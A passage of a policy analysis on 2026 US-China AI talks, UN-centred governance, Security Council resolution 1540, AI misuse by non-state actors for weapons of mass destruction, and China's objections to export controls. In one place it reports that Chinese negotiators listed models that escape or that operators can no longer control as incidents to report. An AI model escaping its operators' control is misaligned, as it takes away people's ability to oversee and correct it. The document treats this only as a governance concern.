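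American officials brought non-state actors into the 2026 talks between the US and China. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models from non-state actors. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, compares this with China's statement of 19 May, in which a spokesperson confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to the commentary, only Bessent's version included the protocol and non-state actors.

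Bessent's aim is also awkward for China. He wanted to keep the models away from non-state actors, but Chinese companies release almost all of their models openly, so anyone can already get them. China could more easily agree to stop terrorists from using models in particular ways than to stop them from obtaining the models.

Concern about cyberattacks did more to restart these talks than concern about WMD. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the restart to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. An earlier round in Geneva in May 2024 had achieved little, partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

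The first session of the new dialogue took place in September in the United States, during the eighth round of trade consultations. China's Commerce Ministry announced it but gave no details of what the two sides discussed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The setting suggests that economic officials were in charge, at least for China.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, where he told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue, exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and jointly guard against its abuse and malicious use, according to Xinhua. He did not specify any users or weapons. Xinhua's bulletin *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and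 the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), described China's one-page statement as light on details. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

An incident channel could help against AI misuse. If an American company noticed somebody in a third country using its model to plan a nerve agent attack, Washington could warn Beijing, or the reverse. Whether either government would do so depends on what the two sides count as an incident. The clearest Chinese indication comes from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"), by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It cited people close to the Chinese negotiators, who expected the November round to discuss how to classify and grade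 AI risks. They also expected it to settle which incidents the two sides must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one side does not report. The examples given were models that escape or that their operators can no longer control, and terrorists and weapons did not come up.

The proposed consequences for failing to report are more demanding than anything in China's published texts on AI. Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked outlet, discussed them for a channel between the two governments. Beijing may be more willing to accept firm procedures when it negotiates them directly with Washington, though the outlet's coverage is not an official negotiating text.

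The American agenda was similar. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

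Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump listed "superintelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, back in Washington the next day, said he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails". BigGo is a news aggregator, and Xinhua's account mentions no agreement on rules, so these claims need confirmation from a published text.

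It is also unclear whether the separate AI dialogue planned for November took place, as no public account of it had appeared by early December. When asked for a date on 8 October, China's Foreign Ministry declined to give one and referred the question to the responsible department, Beijing Daily reported. The talks have produced an agreed channel and a promise to keep talking, but no known commitment from China on non-state actors and WMD.

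### Unofficial work on the same problem

Specialists disagree on how much the official dialogue should attempt. The analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, thinks it could define red lines on subjects including biosecurity and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too ambitious. They want the two governments to exchange information about models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build, and to share methods of testing for this before release. But they argue that each side should act for its own reasons, without bargaining, and that the talks should not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms.

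Their argument is persuasive for two governments that distrust each other, because exchanging test methods requires no concessions. It is less helpful for the other 191 UN members. If Washington and Beijing each improve their own safeguards, that places no duty on a third country where a company releases a capable model, and only a wider rule could do so.

Since 2019 Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have also brought together former officials and scholars for an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, including the danger from non-state actors. Participants in such dialogues can test definitions and discuss scenarios that serving diplomats would avoid. Some advise their governments, but none can commit their governments to anything. In October 2026 Brookings experts discussed practical ways to conduct the new official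 dialogue, and China Daily covered the discussion in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Coverage in a state newspaper suggests some official interest in these ideas but is weak evidence that Beijing accepts them.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an intelligence service gives a militia money and a specialised AI model to help it develop a nerve agent. The sponsor will say the militia acts alone, while the sponsor's enemies will call it an arm of the state. The law covers both cases. If the militia is separate, the sponsor has broken the ban on support in paragraph 1 of resolution 1540. If it is an arm of the state, the sponsor has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention, assuming the state is a party. Arguably, the militia is a non-state actor in both cases, because a party to the convention cannot lawfully authorise anybody to make a nerve agent.

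Establishing who supplied the model would be harder than settling the law, because the 1540 Committee has no power to investigate. China's September statement condemned terrorists, extremists and criminals without mentioning sponsors. Beijing could probably accept a sentence that repeated paragraph 1 of Resolution 1540, which it voted for in 2004, but a procedure for accusing states would be much harder for it to accept.

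A company might, without testing it or intending harm, publish the weights of a model that gives good advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. China's usual formula covers terrorist, extremist and criminal groups, so it would not cover this company. Resolution 1540 hardly covers it either. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards without the developer's knowledge, so acting only against the eventual terrorist may be too late.

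The March statement is the only one of the three that might cover this case, because it called for states to regulate the technology itself. But in September Fu encouraged countries to embrace open source. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure on open models as a way to hold back Chinese companies. The United States does not restrict its own open models either, and the Trump administration praised their "geostrategic value" in its 2025 AI Action Plan. A rule could avoid a dispute about openness by requiring tests only for dangerous biological, chemical or nuclear knowledge. China's own framework treats that knowledge as a special risk, so Beijing would have a domestic argument for accepting the narrower rule.

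The East Turkistan Islamic Movement is the obvious example of a movement that Beijing calls terrorist and others do not. China blames this Uyghur militant group for attacks in its Xinjiang region, and a UN sanctions committee listed it in 2002. The United States removed it from one of its terrorism lists in 2020, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed. China rejects this and applies the name to the Turkistan Islamic Party, whose fighters have been active in Syria.

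In 2025 Syria's new government began to take many of those fighters into its army. A man whom Beijing regards as a terrorist may therefore now be a soldier acting under the lawful authority of a state. When the Council lifted sanctions on Syria's president that November, China alone abstained, citing its concerns about foreign fighters. Such disputes also affect general texts on terrorism. In September 2026 the Council issued its first presidential statement on the subject in five years, after reportedly tense talks over references to specific groups and the language on new technology, according to *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a UN News report republished by Global Issues.

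China's phrase "extremist forces" would make the problem worse. Regulations that Xinjiang adopted in 2017 count face veils and "abnormal" beards among the signs of extremism, so other governments would be reluctant to accept a binding duty to suppress "extremist" uses of AI unless the text defined the term. They could fear that China would cite the duty against exiles or religious groups with no connection to weapons. Resolution 1540 mostly avoids this dispute because its central prohibitions depend on what people try to do with WMD rather than on whether a government calls them terrorists. If a text on AI misuse kept the 1540 definition, China would give up only the phrase "extremist forces", because the text would still cover any militant who tried to build such a weapon outside a state's lawful authority.

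## UN-centred governance and broad consensus: who should write the rules

Governments could settle whom a rule on AI misuse targets by borrowing resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor, but they would still have to agree on who writes the rule. China says the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI and that new norms should rest on "broad consensus". It has defined neither phrase, so their meaning has to be inferred from how China uses them.

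China uses the phrase "UN-centred governance" mostly to say what it rejects. In 2023 it opposed "exclusive groups", and in its 2025 arms control white paper it denied that rules made by blocs could replace universally accepted ones. By that standard, a code written by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, could not serve as global rules. But China does not rule out every agreement outside the UN, since it is talking to the United States about AI incidents and has founded its own AI organisation.

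Opening an agreement to all countries is apparently not enough to get China to join. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, adopted a binding AI treaty in May 2024 and opened it to other countries. China has not signed it, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026). The treaty's human rights content may explain this better than its European origin. Mills also describes a declaration at the UN in September 2026, in which Finland, Norway and 20 other countries called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI systems before deployment and raised the possibility of an oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. China did not sign this either. That fits its dislike of small groups, but the United States and Britain did not sign, so the content may have mattered more.

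At the UN, "consensus" normally means that states adopt a text without a vote because nobody objects strongly enough to ask for one. "Broad" consensus sounds looser, but China has never given a number or said whether the leading AI powers must be part of it. It does insist that developing countries be included. In August 2025 Iraq, speaking in the General Assembly for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, called for their "full inclusion" in shaping AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The demand has a factual basis, since a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, overwhelmingly developing ones, belonged to none of the major international AI governance initiatives, according to Mills (2026) in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*.

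### Assembly or Council

"UN-centred" could refer to the General Assembly, where developing countries hold a majority but can only make recommendations, or to the Security Council, where China can veto rules that would bind every state.

Chinese diplomats usually refer only to "the UN" when they talk about AI, without specifying a body. In July 2024 Fu Cong called it "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. That description fits the General Assembly, where every member has a seat, much better than the Security Council. Fu also supported a possible Assembly resolution on military AI. Two years later, China Daily (2026) reported that he told a briefing for more than 70 countries and international organisations that the UN was "the main channel and the main platform" for AI governance, again without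 naming a body.

When China calls for UN-centred governance of AI in general, it most likely means governance by the General Assembly and the bodies under it. Its actions also support this reading. It led a General Assembly resolution on AI training and assistance in 2024, and the Assembly created both of the UN AI bodies that China supports by name. China has made no known proposal for a Security Council resolution on AI.

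On WMD, however, China works in the Security Council and its 1540 Committee. In the Council in March 2026, it asked all countries to regulate AI to prevent proliferation. A text on AI misuse would concern both AI and WMD, and China has not said whether it would follow its approach to AI or its approach to WMD.

In the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Many of them would be reluctant to leave the subject to the fifteen members of the Security Council. Guterres proposed roles for both bodies when he spoke to the Council in November, Xinhua reported. He wanted states to use the Assembly's two AI bodies to agree on common baselines for advanced systems and common ways to evaluate their risks. He gave the Council a narrower "special duty" to keep competition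 over technology from destabilising peace. AI misuse falls somewhere between these two tasks.

Mills attributes another document to China, the "Global Governance: Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026. According to Mills, it calls for UN-centred regulation and more open-source cooperation, so that developing countries gain access to advanced AI and a voice in the rules. The article is weak evidence of what the Vision contains, because it does not quote the document and it describes China's new AI organisation as a proposal months after 29 countries had signed the founding agreement. Nothing in its summary of the Vision favours the Assembly over the Council.

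A Chinese scholar's proposal is closer to the 1540 model than the government's position is. In September 2026 Liao Fan, who directs an institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, warned in the state-run Guangming Daily that terrorists and criminals could use open models or paid access to commercial ones to produce dangerous materials. Liao suggested mechanisms inspired by nuclear non-proliferation regimes to monitor AI misuse and share information about it within a UN-centred system, according to ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026). He was writing as a scholar, although the article's headline presents his suggestion as a demand by Beijing. The nuclear comparison also does not settle which body should write the rules, because states negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty among themselves, while the Security Council imposed resolution 1540.

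### The objection to laws made by the Council

The Security Council traditionally dealt with particular crises, for example by ordering one state to leave another's territory. Resolution 1540 works more like a treaty, with general duties for every state and no end date, but no state had to sign or ratify it. The Council had imposed such duties once before, in resolution 1373 of 2001, which obliged all states to suppress the financing of terrorism.

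Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of about 120 mostly developing countries in which China is an observer, have argued since 2004 that fifteen states should not make law for all the others, and that a country should normally be bound only by rules it has accepted. They have also pointed out that the lawmakers are unequal, since each permanent member has nuclear weapons and can veto any attempt to enforce the rules against itself.

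The drafting process made these worries worse. Datan (2005) recounts in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the five permanent members circulated a first draft among themselves in October 2003 and kept the formal negotiations to themselves until March 2004, although drafts leaked widely. States outside the group asked whether the Council was becoming a legislature, whether the resolution would legitimise the weapons of states that already had them, and why it did not mention disarmament.

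They got some changes. The negotiators added a reference to disarmament once the draft reached the wider Council, and another after an open debate on 22 April in which non-members could speak. They also deleted "illicit acquisition", a phrase implying that some countries could acquire these weapons lawfully. Datan suspects that the American and British sponsors had expected the demand on disarmament and held the concession back as a bargaining chip.

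States that disliked the method still accepted the result, partly because the alternatives had stalled. Datan notes that negotiations on a nuclear terrorism treaty had stalled in the Assembly's legal committee, and that efforts to start talks on fissile material, the essential ingredient of a nuclear weapon, had been stuck for years in the Conference on Disarmament. The Assembly did adopt the nuclear terrorism treaty in April 2005, which supports the case for negotiating there. But the treaty came a year after resolution 1540, covered only one class of WMD and bound only the states that joined, which supports the case for acting through the Security Council.

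The Movement has since repeated in its summit documents that the Council should not define what laws states must pass, and that the Assembly should deal with terrorists and WMD in a way that includes all states. India has introduced an Assembly resolution on preventing terrorists from acquiring WMD every year since 2002, and the Assembly normally adopts it without a vote. A paragraph on AI in that resolution would not be binding, but it would avoid the dispute over Council legislation.

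China's language about "universally accepted" norms and the voice of developing countries is close to the Movement's, but China voted for resolution 1540 and still counts it among the important legal instruments on non-proliferation. It also voted for resolution 1373 and, in 2014, for resolution 2178, which obliged all states to criminalise travel to join terrorist groups abroad.

These votes suggest that China accepts lawmaking by the Council as an exception, where the threat comes from non-state actors and each state writes its own law. That position would be coherent, and a narrow rule on AI misuse could fit it. A less generous explanation is that China has little to fear from Council lawmaking because it holds a veto, so it can sympathise with the non-aligned complaint without giving anything up. Datan's history lends this some support. China was the last of the five permanent members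 to agree to resolution 1540, and did so only after the drafters had removed the word "interdict", meaning to stop and search shipments. It held out for a limit on enforcement, which would not have answered the complaint that the Council was legislating at all.

The objection matters even if China does not share it. Developing countries normally hold enough of the ten elected seats to deny a Council text the nine votes it needs. If they resisted, China could let the text fail or cite their resistance as proof that the text lacked broad consensus.

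### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly established the two UN bodies that China supports through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality. Its annual report summarises existing research and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond.

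The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to companies, researchers and other groups as well as governments. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. Mills reports that El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and that the second is due in New York in May 2027.

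The Assembly limited both bodies to the "non-military domain". This probably does not exclude AI misuse, because a terrorist making chemical weapons is not a military user in the ordinary sense, and the resolution lists "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI among the Dialogue's seven topics. But the list does not include terrorism or weapons, and a government that wanted to keep them off the agenda could cite the military exclusion.

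The panel could still help a sponsor of a binding text. Governments disagree over how much AI helps someone build a weapon, and a summary of the evidence by experts from many countries would be more persuasive to developing countries than one from Washington or London. Two of the panel's 40 members are Chinese: Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud computing specialist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). They do not formally represent Beijing, but China would find it harder to dismiss a finding they had agreed to.

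The panel's weakness is its lack of US support. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against when the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

The next real decision comes in 2027. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The results will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy, during the session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may also use that review to decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. The next review of resolution 1540 is due at about the same time, so governments could raise AI misuse in both places within a few months. If China wanted a UN rule on such misuse, it could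 ask for the subject to become a priority area. Asking would take little effort, so not asking would be some evidence that China doesn't want such a rule.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026, is outside the UN. Its first members are mostly low- and middle-income countries. According to China Daily, Fu listed its tasks in his July briefing as capacity-building (training, equipment and other help with AI), policy dialogue, technical cooperation and AI applications. He did not describe any power to make binding rules or carry out inspections, and neither he nor the Foreign Ministry mentioned a task concerning security or misuse. The founding agreement could contain more than these summaries, especially in its general clauses on purposes, but officials introducing a new body would normally mention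 a security role if it had one.

Fu said that the organisation would "complement and reinforce" the UN's work and that every country was welcome. Senior UN officials have treated it as a partner. Guterres spoke at the signing ceremony, and his technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, told Fu's briefing that the Shanghai conference was a significant step for AI capacity-building. He added that the UN "should remain the inclusive home for AI governance", which may have been a polite way of saying that the new organisation should not take over that role. Pakistan's ambassador praised the organisation as a way for developing countries to build their own abilities, and a Zambian diplomat welcomed what China had offered in Shanghai on computing power.

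Mills calls the organisation a rival bloc that draws in poorer countries faster than the UN can reach them. The rivalry is plausible in "policy dialogue", which is also the purpose of the UN's Global Dialogue, because officials from a small ministry may only have time for one of them. A government that depends on the new organisation for training and computing power may also hesitate to oppose China on AI elsewhere. There is less competition over training, because the panel and the Dialogue have no training programmes.

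The organisation also falls short of the broad consensus China calls for, since its 29 founders are only about 15 per cent of the UN's membership. China can answer that the organisation is not an exclusive group, because it is open to all, and that it does not make rules for non-members. That answer holds as long as the organisation limits itself to training and technical projects. If it started to write safety standards and China then presented them as global norms, China would be doing what it accuses others of.

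On AI misuse, the organisation could mainly offer practical help. Many states would need trained officials and model laws to carry out a binding rule, and a body set up for capacity-building could supply them. It could not replace the rule, because it has few members, most leading AI companies are based in non-member states, and Fu's list of tasks includes no enforcement.

### The November 2026 vote

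China's idea of broad consensus was tested in late November 2026, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, passed a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The vote exposed a split that earlier decisions had mostly avoided.

| Date | Assembly decision on AI | Result | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American-led resolution on safe AI for development | Adopted without a vote | Co-sponsor |
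| July 2024 | Resolution on capacity-building | Adopted without a vote | Lead sponsor |
| August 2025 | Creation of the panel and the Dialogue | Adopted without a vote | Supported through the Group of 77 and China |
| February 2026 | Approval of the panel's members | Large majority; the United States and Paraguay against | Two Chinese experts on the panel |
| November 2026 | Russian draft, at committee stage | 79 to 57 | In favour, according to TASS |

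Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the 13-point draft, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). It states that human rights must be respected throughout the life of an AI system. RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, citing Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, reported that the draft supports the panel and the Dialogue after their first year and affirms the UN's central coordinating role in the global discussion of AI. The draft also covers technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and the gap between rich and poor countries.

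The opponents objected at least as much to the procedure as to the content. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft tried to influence the review of digital policy before the real discussions had started. EconoTimes reported that Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural, while the United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. RAPSI's account suggests that these included open-source technology, because Chumakov acknowledged complaints that it received too much attention. He said Russia had removed the most disputed passages and had not wanted to split the consensus.

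China voted in favour, along with Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva, which cited the Russian state agency TASS. China is not listed as a co-sponsor, which may indicate some distance from a divisive draft. The number of abstentions is uncertain. EconoTimes reports 47, citing a UN press release, while the Russian outlets report 42. EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions for a trade text that the committee approved at the same time, so it may have given one text's figure for the other. The UN voting record would settle both the number of abstentions and how China voted. The draft goes to the full Assembly in December.

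If the TASS account is right, China voted for a text on AI governance that only 41 per cent of UN members supported and that Britain said lacked consensus. That would mean China does not require broad consensus for every text. One can defend the vote, because the draft is non-binding and mostly concerns development, and China might well set a higher standard for a binding rule. But it has never published a distinction between binding and non-binding texts on this point.

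The result also shows that China is far from speaking for the developing world. The Group of 77 has about 134 members, so more than fifty of them did not vote for the draft. Zambia, whose diplomat had praised China's offers in July, abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the next Dialogue. Mexico voted in favour but asked the others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue.

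The permanent members of the Security Council also split. Russia and China voted for the draft, the United States and Britain opposed it, and France belongs to the European Union, which objected. A binding Council text that divided them in the same way would fail. Sponsors of a rule on AI misuse would be wise to leave out every issue that was disputed here, including open source, digital sovereignty and the future of the UN's AI bodies.

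### Whether broad consensus is a veto for the unwilling

If "broad consensus" is left undefined, any reluctant government can declare that a text lacks it. Under a strict reading, a single state can block everyone else. The Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, has not produced a treaty since it negotiated the nuclear test ban in 1996. Strict consensus on AI may already be impossible because the United States rejects international controls. China can call for a global framework "with broad consensus" knowing that it will probably not have to carry one out soon.

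The looser reading gives Beijing even more freedom, because it could let its view of a text's content decide how much support is enough. It could support a text it likes that passes by 79 votes to 57, then reject another because 120 votes in favour are too few.

The case for consensus rests on how states implement the rules. Resolution 1540 depends on national laws and the officials who apply them, and a government that regards the duty as imposed has little reason to do more than the minimum. Datan thought the distrust left over from 2004 might come more from the process than from the outcome, and that openness would be essential for states to carry out the resolution seriously.

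The record of resolution 1540 partly contradicts this argument. Fifteen states wrote it, yet nearly every UN member has submitted a first report. However, submitting a report does not show that a state enforces the resolution, and the sponsors consulted other states, held an open debate and changed the draft before the vote. This suggests that a Council text can win wide cooperation if its sponsors listen to non-members first, even though non-members cannot vote on it.

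How much consensus a rule needs also depends on what it requires. A criminal law against misusing AI needs every country, because a terrorist group can move to the one place without such a law. A rule requiring developers to test their most capable models needs fewer, because American and Chinese companies make most of those models. If both governments accepted it, the rule would cover much of the danger even if a hundred other countries stayed out. This will become less true as more countries learn to build such models. China does not distinguish between the two kinds of rule, but for the next few years its demand for broad consensus is much easier to justify for criminal laws than for testing.

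Sponsors could try to build broad consensus in the General Assembly before they go to the Security Council. They could seek support for a short paragraph on AI, perhaps in India's annual resolution on terrorists and WMD, and then ask the Council to make the same words binding. If most developing countries had already accepted the paragraph, China could hardly say that the wording lacked broad consensus. The non-aligned complaint would also lose some force, although many states would still object to the Council turning a recommendation into law. The main difficulty is the United States, which opposed the Assembly's last two decisions on AI and would have to accept the Assembly as a first step towards a rule that it could veto in the Council.

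## Capacity-building, peaceful uses and the objection to export controls

Developing countries would probably want something in return for supporting a rule on AI misuse. China has argued since 2021 that any new duties to stop the spread of weapons must come with access to technology for these countries and must not be used to justify further restrictions. It says all states have a right to technology for peaceful purposes, and that some governments restrict it in the name of non-proliferation. This position matters for any text modelled on resolution 1540, because the resolution already requires every state to maintain export controls and sponsors might want to extend them to AI.

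### The claimed right to technology

In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, who heads the arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry, called the peaceful use of science and technology "an inalienable right of all countries under international law", according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). The phrase "inalienable right" comes from Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which applies it to the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The article also gives the treaty's parties a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment, materials and information. The biological and chemical weapons conventions contain similar provisions for their own fields.

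China has widened this right. It sponsored the UN General Assembly resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), which recognises the right of "all States", including those outside the treaties, and covers technology "for peaceful purposes" in general. The resolution does not mention AI, but its wording would cover it.

Western governments read the treaties more narrowly. In 2021 Britain's representative, also speaking for France and the United States, said that none of the three treaties recognises a right to technologies or sensitive materials. He was commenting on a different draft, about science and disarmament, but his point applies equally to China's draft. A right to take part in trade does not oblige any particular seller to sell. The objection is even stronger for AI, because there is no treaty on its peaceful uses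 and the General Assembly cannot create a legal right by recommending one.

China can reply that the treaties do oblige their parties to facilitate exchange, and that a right to take part means little if every supplier refuses. The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids its parties to restrict peaceful trade in chemicals with each other in ways that are incompatible with their obligations under it. The 2024 resolution uses that wording too. This reply works well for a vaccine plant or a reactor, and perhaps for an AI tool that designs vaccines. For a general-purpose chatbot or a shipment of chips, China has a reasonable argument based on fairness but almost none based on existing law.

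### Restrictions in the name of non-proliferation

In its November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office accused "a handful of countries" of restricting developing countries' peaceful use of science and technology "in the name of nonproliferation". The 2024 resolution expresses concern about "undue and increasing restrictions" and attempts to impose them through control arrangements, which are groups of supplier states that agree on what to control. The resolution does not define "undue" or give an example.

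One can answer that export controls exist because sellers cannot know how buyers will use their goods. The same fermenter can be used to make a vaccine or a biological weapon, so licensing officers will inevitably refuse some honest buyers.

China's main grievance, however, is about American controls on AI chips, and that defence applies poorly to them. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It cited WMD, China's military modernisation and human rights abuses as reasons. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964. Denying it chips may slow its military, including work on the weapons it already has, but does not keep WMD from a terrorist group or a new nuclear state.

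The American rules have also changed often. The Commerce Department tightened them in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to most countries, including many developing ones, but withdrew them in May before companies had to comply. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 is powerful but a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. The Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case in January 2026, while keeping its stricter policy for more advanced chips.

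China kept objecting after this partial loosening. On 4 December 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised the abuse of export controls and the building of a "technology iron curtain", Xinhua reported. The revenue arrangement helps his case, because it is hard to call a chip a proliferation danger while taking a share of the proceeds from its sale. The controls can still be defended as a way to keep an American lead in AI or to slow a military rival, but these are not the aims of resolution 1540.

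China's claim to speak for developing countries is less convincing, because it has the world's second-largest economy and its own companies lose the most from the chip controls. For many poorer countries, the cost of chips, electricity and skilled staff is probably a greater obstacle than the need for an American export licence.

### Whether new duties must bring access

Even if the right exists and some governments violate it, that does not mean a new duty to prevent terrorism must depend on access to technology. A country that stops someone from making a nerve agent could be saving its own citizens, so it is not doing the United States a favour. If access were a condition, any government could postpone its duty by saying it had not yet received enough.

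The best reply is that a country with few specialists may pass the required law and then not enforce it because nobody in its police force or customs service knows how. A text on AI misuse could provide for assistance, as resolution 1540 does, perhaps through a fund or a named programme, and this would probably make it more effective.

China's argument combines a request for help with meeting obligations under the rules and a request for access to technology for development. Officials do not need advanced chips to learn how to investigate the misuse of a chatbot. Sponsors could easily agree if China asked only for training and legal advice, but a demand to end chip controls would turn talks on a counter-terrorism text into a trade negotiation, and the United States would almost certainly refuse.

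China's demand that new duties not be used to justify more restrictions is easier to meet. Sponsors could repeat the sentence on peaceful cooperation from the preamble of resolution 1540 and add that the new text does not authorise controls beyond those it lists. The United States would not have to remove any existing controls, but it could not cite the text to justify new ones.

### The General Assembly votes on peaceful uses

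China has taken its argument to the General Assembly four times. Zhang (2021), in *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution*, reported that the first draft was China's first arms-control proposal at the UN in 30 years. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, including on "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. The 2024 version urges states to take concrete measures to promote cooperation and to continue their dialogue, possibly by drafting guiding principles.

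| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, First Committee | 75 | 55 | 43 |
| 2021, General Assembly | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| 2024, First Committee | 102 | 53 | 25 |
| 2024, General Assembly | 105 | 53 | 24 |
| 2024, General Assembly, paragraph on "undue" restrictions only | 92 | 54 | 21 |

The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes before the full General Assembly. The 2021 figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1* and the UN General Assembly's record of its December vote (2021). The 2024 figures come from a report by the UN General Assembly's First Committee (2024) and from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that tracks these votes.

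The Assembly also adopted a version on 7 December 2022. It adopted the latest one on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. Guo told reporters that it had again passed by a large margin but gave no figures. He linked it to AI, saying that AI and other new technologies were advancing quickly while the gap between rich and poor countries grew.

Support for China's text rose by 27 votes between 2021 and 2024, while the number of opponents stayed at 53. Nineteen more states took part in the 2024 vote and eight fewer abstained, so China gained support without winning over the opposing bloc. The opponents in 2024 included the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and every member of the European Union. Russia co-sponsored the text.

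The opponents mainly wanted to protect existing export controls. In 2021 Switzerland said that two paragraphs of the draft wrongly challenged the legitimacy of control regimes. Several states that abstained were closer to China on the principle. Brazil supported a right to technology but complained that China had not accepted proposals to balance the text. Chile defended the regimes as a complement to the treaties, and Argentina said that governments had created the regimes outside the UN because they could not agree on them inside it. By 2024 Brazil was voting in favour and Argentina against.

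India often speaks for developing countries, but in the 2024 committee vote it opposed the paragraph on "undue" restrictions and abstained on the resolution as a whole. It has joined several export control regimes since 2016, which may explain why it did not want the Assembly to question them. Even Iran, which has complained about technology restrictions for decades, abstained on that paragraph, though it voted for the resolution.

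In the same 2024 session, the Assembly adopted India's resolution on terrorists and WMD without a vote. A text that also covered access to technology, on which states disagree, could lose that agreement. The risk is greater in the Security Council, because three permanent members, the United States, Britain and France, voted against China's resolution. Any of them could veto a binding text that repeated its language on export controls.

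China has also shown that it will let this dispute influence its votes on other texts. In 2021 its representative said that China supported the basic elements of an American-backed text on compliance with arms control agreements, but would vote against it. He criticised the American record on compliance and noted that the United States had asked other states to oppose China's draft. The compliance text passed by 166 votes to 3, with only North Korea and Iran joining China. China could protest in this way without blocking the text, but a similar protest vote in the Security Council would be a veto.

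### What China told the 1540 Committee in 2024

China set out its view of export controls most clearly at the 1540 Committee's open briefing in October 2024. In *Statement by Counselor Wu Jianjian at the Open Briefing*, China's representative called resolution 1540 "an important pillar" of non-proliferation and praised the improvement in national export controls over the previous 20 years. Wu accepted that "essential" controls are "a necessity in the interest of international security", but said that "unjustified" controls must end and that no control should come at the expense of peaceful uses.

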